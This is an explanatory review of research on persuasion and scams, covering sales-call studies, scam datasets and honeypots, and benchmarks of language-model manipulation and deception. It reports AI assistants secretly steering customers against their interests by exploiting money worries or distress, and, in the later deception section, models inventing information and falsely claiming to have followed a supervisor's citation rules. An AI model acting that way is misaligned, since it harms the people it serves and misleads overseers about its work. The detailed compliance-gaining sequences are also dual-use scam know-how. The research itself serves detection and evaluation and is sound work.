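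People who block a sale often respond to where a question is leading rather than the question itself. In Humă's thesis, a saleswoman asked a receptionist for a manager's name. The receptionist said that the manager would have nothing different to tell her, so there was "no point really". The receptionist was turning down the sales call that would probably follow. A block therefore exposes the caller's purpose, which the small, harmless-looking questions had hidden.

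Humă describes four ways in which salespeople deal with a block:

- **Challenging it.** The saleswoman who spoke to the head teacher pointed out that his contract would eventually expire. He ended the call.
- **Going around it.** One man said there was no point in a meeting because he could not judge whether the service would help his company. The salesperson asked what the company spent on calls, and the man had no idea. He did agree that a finance director would know, and the salesperson asked to bring the director to the meeting. The man said "possibly".
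- **Countering it.** A saleswoman offered a window company advertising space in a school folder. The man she spoke to said that schools and windows did not go together. She replied that all kinds of businesses advertised in her folders, and he thanked her for her time.
- **Making the offer again.** Another man said that his company did its own marketing. The salesperson answered "absolutely", then described his service afresh as something different from ordinary advertising, and exclusive to one firm. After two seconds of silence the man said "go on".

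The attempts that made progress avoided arguing with the refusal. In one, the salesperson used the man's lack of knowledge as a reason to invite somebody else. In the other, he agreed with the objection and carried on as if it did not apply. Humă calls challenging a block ineffective, which fits the school call. Going around the block failed when the saleswoman tried it on the window company, but a handful of closely analysed examples is not enough to rank the four methods.

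Stalls leave the salesperson more options, because the target has not said no. Targets commonly stall by asking for information by email or suggesting a call in a week or two. Salespeople tend to accept the delay in principle and then propose a firmer commitment. When one man asked for an email, the salesperson said there was too much on offer to send, and suggested that a colleague visit for half an hour and then send only what he needed. The man said "okay", and the salesperson, who had the diary open, asked about late February.

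The man who had said "possibly" to a meeting with his finance director then stalled, saying he wanted to speak to his managing director first and asking for a call at the end of the following week. The salesperson offered to send a provisional calendar invitation, which they could move later if necessary. This meant the meeting would go ahead unless the man cancelled it, whereas under his plan nothing would happen until he agreed. The salesperson had secured the meeting by the end of the call.

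### A whole sequence, from request to outcome

The following invented example combines these moves. Nadia is organising a book sale at the local library and runs into her neighbour Owen.

1. **Preparation.** Nadia asks whether Owen still has all those boxes of paperbacks. He says they are blocking his hallway.
2. **Request.** She asks if he would bring them to the sale on Saturday and run a stall from nine until noon.
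3. **Resistance.** Owen pauses, says he will have to see how the week goes, and suggests that she ask him again on Friday.
4. **Reworked request.** Nadia says that is fine. She will put him down for just the last hour for now, and he can send her a message if it doesn't suit him.
5. **Outcome.** Owen says "okay" and asks where he can park.

Owen stalls at step 3. Nadia accepts his answer politely, then cuts the request from three hours to one and books him provisionally, so that he is expected unless he says otherwise. If he had said he was giving up volunteering altogether, he would have blocked the request, and a provisional booking would have sounded as though she had not listened.

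His "okay" is weak evidence of agreement, since it may just mean that he heard her. His question about parking is better evidence, because it makes sense only if he expects to come. Neither establishes that he turns up on Saturday, just as a target's promise to pay doesn't establish that the target pays.

Nadia has done nothing wrong, since Owen knows what she wants and why, and the book sale is real. A fraudster could use the same sequence for an invented charity. Someone who scored only step 2 would record a failed request, and someone who scored only step 4 would see a considerate message.

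### Did the techniques cause the compliance?

Close study of a call can show how a target responded at a particular point. In one call Chen studied, the target asked whether the money might go to a fraudster's account. The caller, his voice rising, asked how that could possibly be, and the target at once agreed that the number was the same. The exchange is good evidence that the target backed down at that moment, but it doesn't show that a calm answer would have failed.

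Comparing calls is no easier, because recordings reach researchers for reasons related to how the calls went. Chinese journalists chose clips they considered typical. One fraudster recorded her own three-hour call as training material, presumably because it went well. People who post scam calls on YouTube have realised at some point that the call was a scam.

Failed scams also contain persuasive techniques. Ibañez (2024) analysed ten conversations between scammers and speakers of Filipino in which the scam failed. The scammers appealed to emotion, their own credibility and logic. A researcher who collected ten successful scams might have found the same appeals and concluded that they worked. Chen's recordings include people who paid, people who saw through the fraud and people whom the police stopped in time, but the counts of threats, interruptions and loud syllables combine all three groups.

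Even a large collection of calls with known outcomes could mislead researchers, because callers choose their techniques in response to the target. If callers save direct threats for people who resist, threats will occur mostly in difficult calls and may look ineffective. But if people who are taken in stay on the line longer, they will hear more threats, which may make threats look effective. Researchers can avoid this in an experiment by deciding in advance who hears a fear appeal.

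A technique that looks irresistible in a transcript can still fail with most people who hear it. Humă cites an estimate that about 3% of cold calls lead to a meeting. For the tax scam, Tabron quotes figures that US Treasury inspectors released in January 2016. The inspectors had received reports of about 896,000 contacts since October 2013 and knew of just over 5,000 victims, who had paid more than $26.5 million in total. That is about one known victim for every 180 reported contacts. The true ratio is uncertain because many victims never come forward and many contacts go unreported.

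The most direct sign that findings about conversation can change outcomes comes from sales training. Salespeople who took a course based partly on Humă's research reported doubling their appointment rates. The techniques may have helped them, or they may have benefited from the extra attention and confidence that any course can bring. To find out which, a company would have to randomly assign staff to this course or a different one and count the meetings each group arranged.

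## Large collections of scam conversations

Researchers need hundreds or thousands of conversations to learn what close reading cannot show, such as how common threats or tag questions are, whether most scams follow the same course, and whether callers treat older people differently. Because recordings of real victims are scarce, researchers have mostly collected conversations between scammers and people or machines pretending to be victims.

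### Stages in calls with scam baiters

Scam baiters keep scammers on the phone to waste their time, and many post the recordings on YouTube. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues, 2023) covers 341 transcripts, or 90 hours of talk, selected from 825 videos. The scammer posed as a US Social Security official in 138 of them, ran a refund scam in 110, offered technical support in 63, and promised rewards or gift cards in 25.

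To find out whether the scammers followed scripts, Wood and colleagues used a topic model to sort the scammers' turns into 50 topics by the words they contained. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to each type of scam. In this kind of model, every turn comes from one of a few unseen states, each with its own typical topics. Fitting the model gives an estimate of how likely a call is to move from one state to another. They named each state after reading the turns assigned to it.

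The Social Security calls needed eleven states and the reward calls only five. Except for the reward scams, which had too little data, the types followed the same broad order: a greeting, an explanation of a problem, instructions, and an attempt to get money. A Social Security caller, for example, described crimes committed under the target's number, had the target confirm their identity, and often handed the call to a "supervisor" before the payment.

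The order of the stages is more certain than their number. An earlier list from Macquarie University, where the team worked, also had four stages, but they were introduction, assistance, threat and payment. In the paper, threats are spread across the call instead of having their own stage. To check the model, three of the researchers labelled only one transcript of each type by hand. Their labels agreed moderately with the model's for three types and poorly for reward scams.

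Counting showed that in three of the four types, casual chat tended to occur next to talk about payment, a pattern that would be hard to see in a single call. Scammers may chat at that point to keep the target's trust, but a baiter who is asked for money also has reason to change the subject. Wood and colleagues suspect that both happen.

Baiters also talk a great deal, speaking about 399,000 words in these calls against the scammers' 423,000. For *Dial One for Scam* (2016), researchers posed as ordinary computer users and called technical-support scammers, mostly avoiding contradicting the scammers. In five transcribed calls, the scammers averaged 1,367 words and the researchers 530. Ordinary targets probably talk more like the researchers than like the baiters, who have an audience to entertain.

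### A honeypot that varied the target

A honeypot is a decoy phone number or account set up to attract scammers and record what they do. In a study published in August 2026, Gan and colleagues analysed 10,211 honeypot calls, about thirty times as many as Wood and colleagues had. The calls contained 330,956 turns, or roughly 32 per call.

The researchers assigned the answering persona at random, so a consistent difference between the calls can be attributed to the persona. Scammers spent about 15% more turns for each extra decade of apparent age. If that rate compounds, a persona who seems to be 70 would keep a scammer talking for about 75% more turns than one who seems to be 30. What the scammers asked for did not change with the persona's apparent age.

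The scammers seem to pursue a fixed set of requests with varying patience. They may expect older people to have more savings or to give in eventually. Or an older-sounding persona may simply take more turns to get through the same script, much as the hard-of-hearing character in the Lenny recordings did. Either way, conversation length is a poor measure of how hard a persuader is pressing. Because the experiment varied the target and not the technique, it doesn't show which techniques work.

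Gan and colleagues also measured how early a scam can be detected. They reported a ROC-AUC of 0.72 from the first line of a call and 0.87 by the eighth. A detector scores each call and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of scams caught against the share of other calls wrongly flagged at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen scam scores higher than a randomly chosen call that is not a scam, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Between the first line and the eighth, the share of such pairs ranked in the wrong order fell by more than half, from 28% to 13%.

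A detector with a good ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms when scams are rare. Suppose one call in 100 is a scam, and a detector catches 80% of scams but also flags 10% of honest calls. Out of 10,000 calls, it would catch 80 scams and flag 990 honest calls, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be correct.

Wood and colleagues identified the type of scam from a single turn with 80–90% accuracy, which seems a better result, but their task was easier. Every call was already known to be a scam, there were four types to choose from, and each type had its own style of greeting.

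### Scams that take days

Collections of phone calls leave out the frauds that depend most on rapport. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a honeypot for these frauds in which a language model plays the target in text conversations. The researchers invented 37 people with jobs, families, hobbies and synthetic selfies, gave them social media accounts, and waited for strangers to write. A person had to approve the first ten exchanges with each stranger.

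One conversation with a pilot version lasted 28 days. A scammer who claimed to be a beautician complimented the posts of "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer, and after five days asked to move to a private messaging app. There they exchanged daily greetings and talked about meals and exercise. The scammer mentioned reading an article about bitcoin, then offered to teach Jason to invest. On day 12, the scammer asked him to install a trading app. When Jason put it off, the scammer said they were worried about him.

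The main deployment ran for seven weeks in the summer of 2025. About 4,725 accounts made contact, and CHATTERBOX talked to 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44.3 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. The typical contact was shorter, because these averages exclude briefer conversations.

Cryptocurrency addresses and payment accounts typically appeared only after 70 or more messages, and few conversations got that far. Only 2.9% of all conversations contained a cryptocurrency address, and 3.7% contained an account with the payment service Cash App. CHATTERBOX is therefore a much better record of how scammers build trust than of how they take money.

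Scammers tested the target too. They asked for a selfie in 20.1% of conversations, and some asked outright whether they were talking to a real person. A few brought up the subject of scammers and asked if the target had met any, as Carter's "Dan" did with Peggy.

The decoy's instructions shaped some of what it collected. The model played someone lonely and trusting, and whenever a scammer proposed a payment method, it made excuses so that the scammer would suggest another. The number of methods scammers offered therefore partly reflects those excuses.

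### Scams as sequences of techniques

Victims' written reports cover far more scams than any honeypot. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma et al., 2026) uses 177,989 reports that people submitted to Scam Tracker, a Better Business Bureau website. One language model picked out the reports that described several exchanges. A second model divided each of these into initial contact, engagement and termination, and labelled the scammer's actions using a list of nine psychological techniques, including authority, liking, and fear and intimidation. For example, one victim reported a text message saying that her bank account would be suspended within 24 hours unless she followed a link. The model labelled this action as urgency, fear, and a made-up story to gain trust.

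After cleaning, 11,573 scams remained. Sun and colleagues used them to test whether a computer could detect that a scam was about to enter its final stage, such as a demand for payment. BERT, a small language model they trained on the task, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.83. A formula that used only the number of rounds so far reached 0.78, so the wording of the conversation added fairly little. Four general-purpose models with no special training scored between 0.63 and 0.70, worse than the formula. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since come out.

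Predicting the scammer's next moves was also hard. When models were told how many actions remained, the best recovered 64% of the scammer's actions, and none recovered more than 51% of the techniques. Models often produced a plausible continuation that missed the step the scammer took.

Treating a scam as a sequence is better than just counting techniques, because the same appeal to fear may serve a different purpose at the start than at the end. But Sun and colleagues' method limits what their sequences can show. They required every round of engagement to contain at least one technique, and merged or moved anything that did not, so most of the small talk that fills CHATTERBOX's conversations would disappear. The scams average just under four rounds, and the original reports about 275 words. Accounts that short would reduce the 14,000 messages between "Avery" and "Mandy" to a few lines. The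 technique labels are also the least reliable part of the data. Three reviewers checked 200 cases, and all three rated the labels lower than the summaries, the division into rounds or the quotations.

### Why some collections are full of threats

Threats are frequent in Chen's Chinese recordings. The Social Security scammers in Wood and colleagues' transcripts talked about arrest warrants and jail, and some got angry when interrupted. But Gan and colleagues found that threats were rare in their honeypot calls. A language model that classified each CHATTERBOX conversation as a whole detected attempts to be liked in 95.7%, appeals to authority in 12.9%, and appeals to scarcity or urgency in 6.7%.

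Some of this gap comes from the different units used. Chen counted clauses, while Spokoyny and colleagues counted conversations in which a technique appeared at all. A frightening call may contain only two or three threats among a hundred turns, so threats would be a small share of its clauses even though the whole call would count as one containing threats.

Country is the least convincing explanation. The American Social Security calls closely resemble the Chinese police calls: both involve an official, a crime committed in the target's name, and the prospect of arrest. But nobody has compared the same scam in both countries with the same method, so a smaller national difference could still exist.

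The type of scam explains more. Wood and colleagues' calls all came from the same kind of source and involved American scams, but the threats of arrest came from the Social Security scammers, while the technical-support scammers were polite and built rapport. Most of Chen's callers posed as police officers. CHATTERBOX deliberately left out scams that make their demand at once, such as those about tax debts, which partly explains its low figure for urgency.

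Synthetic Chinese calls point in the same direction. In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), 28.7% of fake kidnapping calls reached a demand for money and only 5.7% involved gathering information, compared with between 69% and 98.6% in the other types of scam. A language model wrote these calls, so they are weak evidence about real criminals.

The source of the data probably widens the gap. Journalists selected Chen's recordings, and baiters choose what to post. One channel, which published many Social Security scams, supplied 129 of the 341 baiting transcripts. Targets also behave differently. If callers save direct threats for people who resist, they have more reason to threaten a baiter who stalls for an hour than a decoy that plays along.

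On this evidence, scam type seems to be the main cause, and the choice of recordings and the target's behaviour seem to contribute. Researchers could check this by comparing how often callers who pose as officials threaten honeypots, baiters and real victims.

### Decoys and victims

Like the Lenny calls, conversations with decoys are good evidence of how scammers behave, but not of how victims do. Baiters often play the ideal victim at first and then lead the call further off track, so the later stages of Wood and colleagues' transcripts are the least reliable. The decoys also never paid. CHATTERBOX never installed the trading app, and the researchers who called technical-support scammers hung up soon after hearing the price. Conversations with decoys can therefore show how often scammers use a technique, but not how well it works.

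Some recordings of real cases exist. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) uses transcripts of 571 Korean voice-phishing cases from 2015 to 2019, all with verified recordings. A policy researcher affiliated with the Korean National Police Agency released the transcripts in anonymised form. The study's audio comes from actors reading them aloud, not from the original recordings. Comparing such transcripts with honeypot calls would show how much decoys distort the conversation.

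Victims can also describe what happened after they paid, which decoys cannot. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, interviewed 71 people in the Chinese city of Chongqing who had reported a fraud to the police. The researchers identified three stages in their accounts. First, a believable contact wins some trust. Then small rewards or alarming news raise hope or fear. Finally, the person keeps paying even as contradictions appear. The turning point often came when a promised payout suddenly ran into a problem. One person was told that a loan had been frozen and would be released only after another transfer. The hope of a gain had become a fear of losing money already sent, which a target who has sent nothing would hardly feel.

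These are memories, though, from people who already knew they had dealt with a scammer. Huang and colleagues warn that interviewees may have misremembered their feelings or made sense of them afterwards. For example, someone may recall being swept along when at the time they thought it through and reached the wrong conclusion.

The researchers also surveyed 4,722 students and staff at a Chongqing university, 409 of whom, all students, had confirmed experience of fraud. People who scored higher on gullibility were more likely to be among these victims. But the victims filled in the questionnaire after the fraud, and being cheated may have led them to rate themselves as more gullible. Only 112 of the 409 had gone to the police. The others most often said they hadn't because they had lost little money. Interviews that start from police records, like those in the first part of the study, will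 therefore tend to miss smaller frauds.

### Honest calls can be urgent too

Finding the features that set scams apart also requires honest calls for comparison. *A Multilingual Behavioral Speech Dataset for Vishing and Social Engineering Detection* (Hmimou, Tabaa and colleagues, 2026) presents VISHGUARD, a dataset of 3,000 synthetic calls in English, French and Arabic, half fraudulent and half honest. Each lasts between 10 and 90 seconds, and a single computer voice reads the whole call. Annotators labeled the calls for authority, scarcity, urgency, reward and threat, and agreed closely with one another.

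Their agreement shows that people can recognise urgency in a script, but not that urgency is a sign of fraud. Hmimou and colleagues wrote such pressure into the fraudulent scripts and mostly kept it out of the legitimate ones. They caution that real legitimate calls can be urgent or invoke institutional authority, while real scams can be indirect and apply little pressure. A detector trained on VISHGUARD could therefore fail in the same way as a search for urgent words, and miss the patient beautician who wrote to Jason. Hmimou and colleagues say future versions should include harder cases of both kinds.

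## Tests that score single messages

Researchers who test language models for persuasion often score a single text or model reply, because that is much easier than scoring a conversation. In one kind of test, people read an argument and report whether their views have changed, which measures efficacy. In the other, a judge checks a reply for manipulative content, which measures propensity.

### Asking readers whether a message persuaded them

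Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an early test of this kind, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in April 2024. Its researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as whether to regulate emotional AI companions, and wrote opposing claims about each. Models and human volunteers wrote arguments of about 250 words for these claims. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated their support again. Each argument's score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over three readers.

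The study involved 3,832 people. Newer models scored higher than older ones, and the best, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the human writers. Most readers' opinions shifted by one point or not at all. The models wrote under four instructions, and the most persuasive arguments overall came from the instruction that let them invent facts and sources. Unlike a doubtful target on the phone, a reader in this kind of test cannot ask the writer where a statistic came from.

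Anthropic also showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, to check that ratings did not drift for unrelated reasons. These ratings hardly changed, but that does not rule out people changing other ratings to please the researchers. Someone might raise their rating by a point on a claim about AI companions, where no answer is obviously wrong, but still not deny that water freezes at 0°C.

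OpenAI used a different method in the January 2025 system card, or safety report, for its o3-mini model. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI had models reply to existing posts, and human raters scored these replies and persuasive replies from forum members on a scale from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 ratings to calculate how often a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one. The figure was roughly 80–90% for o3-mini and two other models.

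That figure doesn't measure the size of the advantage, since a model could win most comparisons by a small margin. The raters also hadn't posted the opinions themselves, so their scores measure how persuasive the replies sounded to a bystander, and a model could do well without changing anyone's mind.

### What replaced these tests

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks it tracks. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the change.

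By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). It says it now bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, in which people talk with a model (Google DeepMind, 2026).

Academic researchers have also moved towards testing models in live conversation. An earlier comparison of 24 models showed each participant only one message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models by having people chat with them, typically for seven turns.

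### Scoring one reply for manipulation

Judge-scored tests are still common. Many borrow the idea of a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own intentions, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for six patterns in chatbots:

- **Brand bias:** favouring the developer's own products.
- **User retention:** fostering a false sense of friendship.
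- **Sycophancy:** being dishonest to reinforce what the user already believes.
- **Anthropomorphism:** posing as a person or claiming human feelings.
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it.
- **Harmful generation:** helping with a harmful request.

DarkBench has 660 prompts, each meant to provoke a particular dark pattern. Some were written by hand and the rest by language models. Fourteen models answered every prompt once, and three language models, from families that were also being tested, judged the 9,240 replies. On average, the judges found the targeted pattern in 48% of replies. Sneaking was the most common at 79% and sycophancy the least common at 13%. The best model showed a dark pattern in 30% of its replies and the worst in 61%.

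The prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% does not estimate how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Harmful generation does not fit well with the other categories, because a chatbot that helps a user do harm has not manipulated that user. The Gemini judge scored Gemini models more leniently on brand bias than the other two judges did.

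A newer test resembles fraud more closely because it gives the model a goal to hide. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service assistants that secretly serve a company's interests. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When told to promote the voucher, the model cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

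The test has four steps:

1. The researchers ask a model 20 times which of two options it recommends, and keep the scenario only if at least 80% of its clear answers agree.
2. They make the other option the company's goal.
3. They write two customer messages that differ in one sentence. In one version money is tight, and in the other it is not an issue.
4. Two language models judge whether each reply pushes the company's option, and whether it uses the customer's situation to do so.

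The test needs the second customer, who is not short of money, because a model can exploit wealth too, for instance by telling someone with plenty of money to buy the upgrade. Suppose the hidden goal raises the rate of exploitation from 2% to 20% for customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 9% for those who are not. The difference between the 18-point and 7-point rises, 11 percentage points, measures how much the model targets money worries. Across nine open models, the measured difference was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 points for emotional distress.

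Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and twelve of those used distress or money worries to do it. The other model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in no more than 2.1% of replies under any of the instructions, so this behaviour is avoidable.

Judges found pushing much easier to recognise than exploitation. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the two model judges scored 0.85 for pushing and 0.60 for exploitation, and two human annotators scored 0.90 and 0.69. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) gives another reason for caution about model judges. It tested how well six models detect manipulative content and found them systematically weak at recognising harm to people's autonomy.

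Even an accurate count of manipulative techniques is a poor measure of their effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured how far 1,035 people's beliefs moved during conversations with a model, then ran existing automated tests on the transcripts. A persuasiveness score had a correlation of only 0.137 with the size of the change, and a detector of manipulative strategies had almost none. These tests covered whole conversations, so giving a judge more text does not solve the problem by itself.

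A low score on one test does not show that a model is safe on other tasks. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models' manipulation rankings on one task did not carry over to another.

### Where single-message tests work well

The main advantage of these tests is their low cost. Recruiting enough people to hold 619,600 conversations would be impractical, but a few models can write and judge that many replies. The tests are also easy to repeat, since a developer can run the same 660 prompts on each new model to see whether its behaviour has improved.

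Single-message tests also give researchers control over what people read. If everyone in a group sees the same text, and people are assigned to groups at random, researchers can attribute a difference in ratings between groups to the texts. Live conversation makes this harder. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes chats of 13 or 15 turns in which a model was supposed to use a dark pattern at five fixed points. The model wrote new turns for each participant, so the researchers could not assume that it had followed the schedule, and they had people check a sample of 150 turns.

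Some frauds consist of a single message. A phishing email or a fake text about a blocked bank account succeeds if the reader follows the link. A single-message test suits this threat, although it should record whether people click rather than whether they agree with an argument. Single-message tests are also useful once a longer study has shown that a certain kind of wording affects people, because a developer can then test new models for that wording without repeating the study.

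### What one message cannot contain

Whether a reply is manipulative can depend on the message before it. For replies that pushed the company's option, Jiang and colleagues replaced the sentence about the customer's situation in the customer's message with its opposite and left the reply unchanged. In 4,226 cases, this changed the judges' verdict on whether the reply was exploitative. A detector given only the reply could do no better than chance on these cases, while one also given the customer's message was right 96.1% of the time.

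Researchers who argue for interactive testing think longer conversations make this problem much worse. Many of the harms people worry about build up gradually from replies that each look harmless. Four features of the recorded calls and messages cannot appear in a single turn.

The first is adaptation. The writer of a single message has to guess the reader's objections, but a persuader in conversation learns them and can tailor a reply to them, as "Peter" did when Julie asked to take things slowly.

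Single-message tests also leave out repair, the process of clearing up misunderstandings in conversation. A reader who doesn't follow an argument can only give it a low rating. On a call, the persuader would have to explain the argument to a confused listener, and might also use the confusion to move past an awkward question.

Trust takes time to build, so a test that scored "Avery's" talk of boxing separately from his later request for money would miss how the talk prepared for the request.

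A single-message test ends before the target can refuse, so a model that accepts the first "no" can get the same score as one that would ask five more times. For anyone worried about fraud, this may be the most serious gap in these tests, because much of the pressure in scam calls comes after the target hesitates.

Tests with fixed prompts also miss how models adjust their replies to what they infer about each user's age, knowledge and state of mind. Replacing model judges with human raters does not remove these limits, because the raters also see only an isolated reply.

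The argument is convincing about what single messages leave out, but it does not establish how much the omissions change the results. Researchers have to measure that by comparing conversation with static text in experiments on people.

### Filters that read one turn at a time

Developers also try to protect people with automatic filters that score single messages from users and models. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional bond over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

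The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-scam dialogues, each covering seven days, and three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers also produced 250 dialogues each for tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chat. The filters checked each turn separately, and one flagged turn was enough to flag the whole dialogue.

| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
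|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

No filter correctly detected a romance scam. The only messages the filters flagged in those dialogues were harmless, including an affectionate joke about awkwardness that OpenAI's filter flagged as harassment. The scammers' messages were warm and attentive, and the same qualities helped a model win trust in the same researchers' week-long study with volunteers.

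The detection rate of zero is weaker evidence against the filters than it seems. OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, and they missed the tax scams as well. Only Llama Guard showed that it could recognise a scam, so its failure on the romance dialogues is the informative one. Those dialogues also gave the filters less to detect than a complete romance scam would have, because they stopped before anyone asked the victim to invest, whereas the tax scams included urgent threats.

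But the early stages of a scam also matter on their own. People who had worked in scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that junior staff build the victim's trust, then pass the victim to a senior colleague who takes the money. A model that did only the junior work might never write an incriminating message.

Making the filters more sensitive would also make them wrongly flag more innocent conversations, especially long ones. The romance dialogues ran to between 30 and 50 turns a day, or about 280 over the week. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent turns and its errors are independent, the chance that all 280 turns of an innocent conversation pass is 0.999^280, or about 0.76. The filter would therefore wrongly flag about 24% of innocent week-long conversations, compared with about 3% of innocent 32-turn calls.

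OpenAI's filter mistakenly flagged 18.8% of the romance dialogues. The same calculation in reverse shows that this corresponds to an error in only about 0.07% of turns, so the filter would look almost perfect in a single-message test. To wrongly flag no more than 1% of innocent conversations of this length, a filter could make only one mistake in about 28,000 turns.

In practice, errors probably cluster, because someone whose jokes trigger the filter once is likely to trigger it again. Fewer conversations would then be affected, though some would set off several alarms. A developer could also require two alarms before acting, which would cut the 24% to about 3% if errors were independent. Neither clustering nor a two-alarm rule helps catch a scam in which every turn looks innocent.

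To catch deception that no single message reveals, a detector has to follow the conversation over time. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for sequences such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. OpenAI already tests its models this way for some other dangers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal the user's intent, but typically no single message does.

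## Simulated conversations between models

Researchers can test persuasion over a whole conversation, without risk to anyone, by having a second language model play the target. Most of these simulations follow the same steps:

1. The researchers write a scenario and give each model private instructions. For example, one model has to persuade a buyer to view a house, and the other plays the buyer.
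2. The models take turns until something ends the conversation, such as the target agreeing, the target recognising a fraud, or a limit on the number of turns.
3. A third model or a person reads the transcript and scores it.

What a simulated conversation measures depends partly on the persuader's instructions. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave every model it tested a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses. Its scores therefore measure how a model pursues an assigned goal, which may differ from how it behaves without one.

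The instructions given to the target model affect how easily it gives in, and the turn limit restricts which scams can succeed. CogManip's conversations last four turns, but in the CHATTERBOX decoy's conversations, payment details typically appeared only after 70 or more messages.

Some researchers write the target's turns in advance. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) fixes all five user turns in each of 1,000 conversations about manipulation in relationships. Every model then faces the same requests, but the user cannot react to what the model says. Other tests leave the conversation open. According to Tan and colleagues, OpenDeception assesses both a model's deceptive intent and the simulated user's trust and susceptibility, which are close to propensity and efficacy.

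### How often simulated scams succeed

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play both scammer and victim, pairing each with every other model and with itself. The models acted out ten types of fraud in English and Chinese, based on cases published by China's Ministry of Public Security. Two people checked the outcome of each of the 18,648 dialogues.

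The scam succeeded in 4.1% to 5.4% of dialogues, depending on the language. The victim explicitly detected it in 33% to 38%, and 30% to 41% ended with no clear result. About a quarter broke down, mainly because safety rules stopped a model from continuing.

The success rate looks similar to the roughly 3% of cold calls that lead to a meeting, but Yuan and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of how well real scams work. They stopped every dialogue at ten turns, and the unresolved ones had lasted more than nine on average. With more turns, some would presumably have ended in success and others in detection.

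Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models because the models consistently refused to play the scammer at the first turn. This makes sense in a study of how scams unfold, but it excludes immediate refusals, which a developer worried about misuse would consider the best possible result.

The study is more informative about what happens within the dialogues. Simulated victims tended to respond to urgency by delaying and to claims of authority by checking them independently. The measured coverage of urgency also differed by language, at 78% for English-speaking scammers and 51% for Chinese-speaking ones. A test run only in English may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in Chinese.

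### What a longer view adds

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a work project instead of a scam. One model carried out 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up while another supervised it and gave feedback. Unexpected events, such as the loss of research data, added pressure. Afterwards, GPT-5 read the whole record and judged whether each exchange was deceptive.

The researchers ran the project 20 times with each of 11 models. The share of deceptive exchanges ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Some of what the auditor counted as deception was presenting outside information as if it came from the company's files, which is less serious than fraud. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

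The study's main contribution is its description of "chains of deception", in which a model departs slightly from its constraints and, unless the supervisor corrects it, goes on to invent information. In a related case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the round when it cited documents. The model claimed to have "internalized" the requirements but kept citing documents incorrectly, which a reader could not have known from the claim alone.

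Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o deceived in 64% of exchanges here but only 29% of the time on an existing short test. The two tests differ in many ways besides length, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of length. A second audit gives a better comparison. The auditor saw only the single step after each event and found deception at an average rate of 43% across four models, compared with 50% when it had the full history. The gap averaged 7.1 percentage points and was widest for GPT-4o, at 12.6.

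In this setting, most of the deception was visible without the conversation history. An auditor with more text may also find more to be suspicious about, so people would need to check the extra cases it flags. The gap between auditing with and without the history could well be larger for scams, because their early turns, unlike an invented statistic, often look harmless on their own.

CogManip looks for patterns over a much shorter span of four turns. Its 1,000 scenarios cover areas such as shopping, life planning and emotional support. Thirteen models each went through all of them, and a judge scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies. Evasive redefinitions and blaming the user for being too sensitive were more common early on. Invented facts and false authority peaked in the middle, and emotional blackmail came late. This order loosely resembles the stages of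 a scam call, although it is hard to distinguish stages in only four turns.

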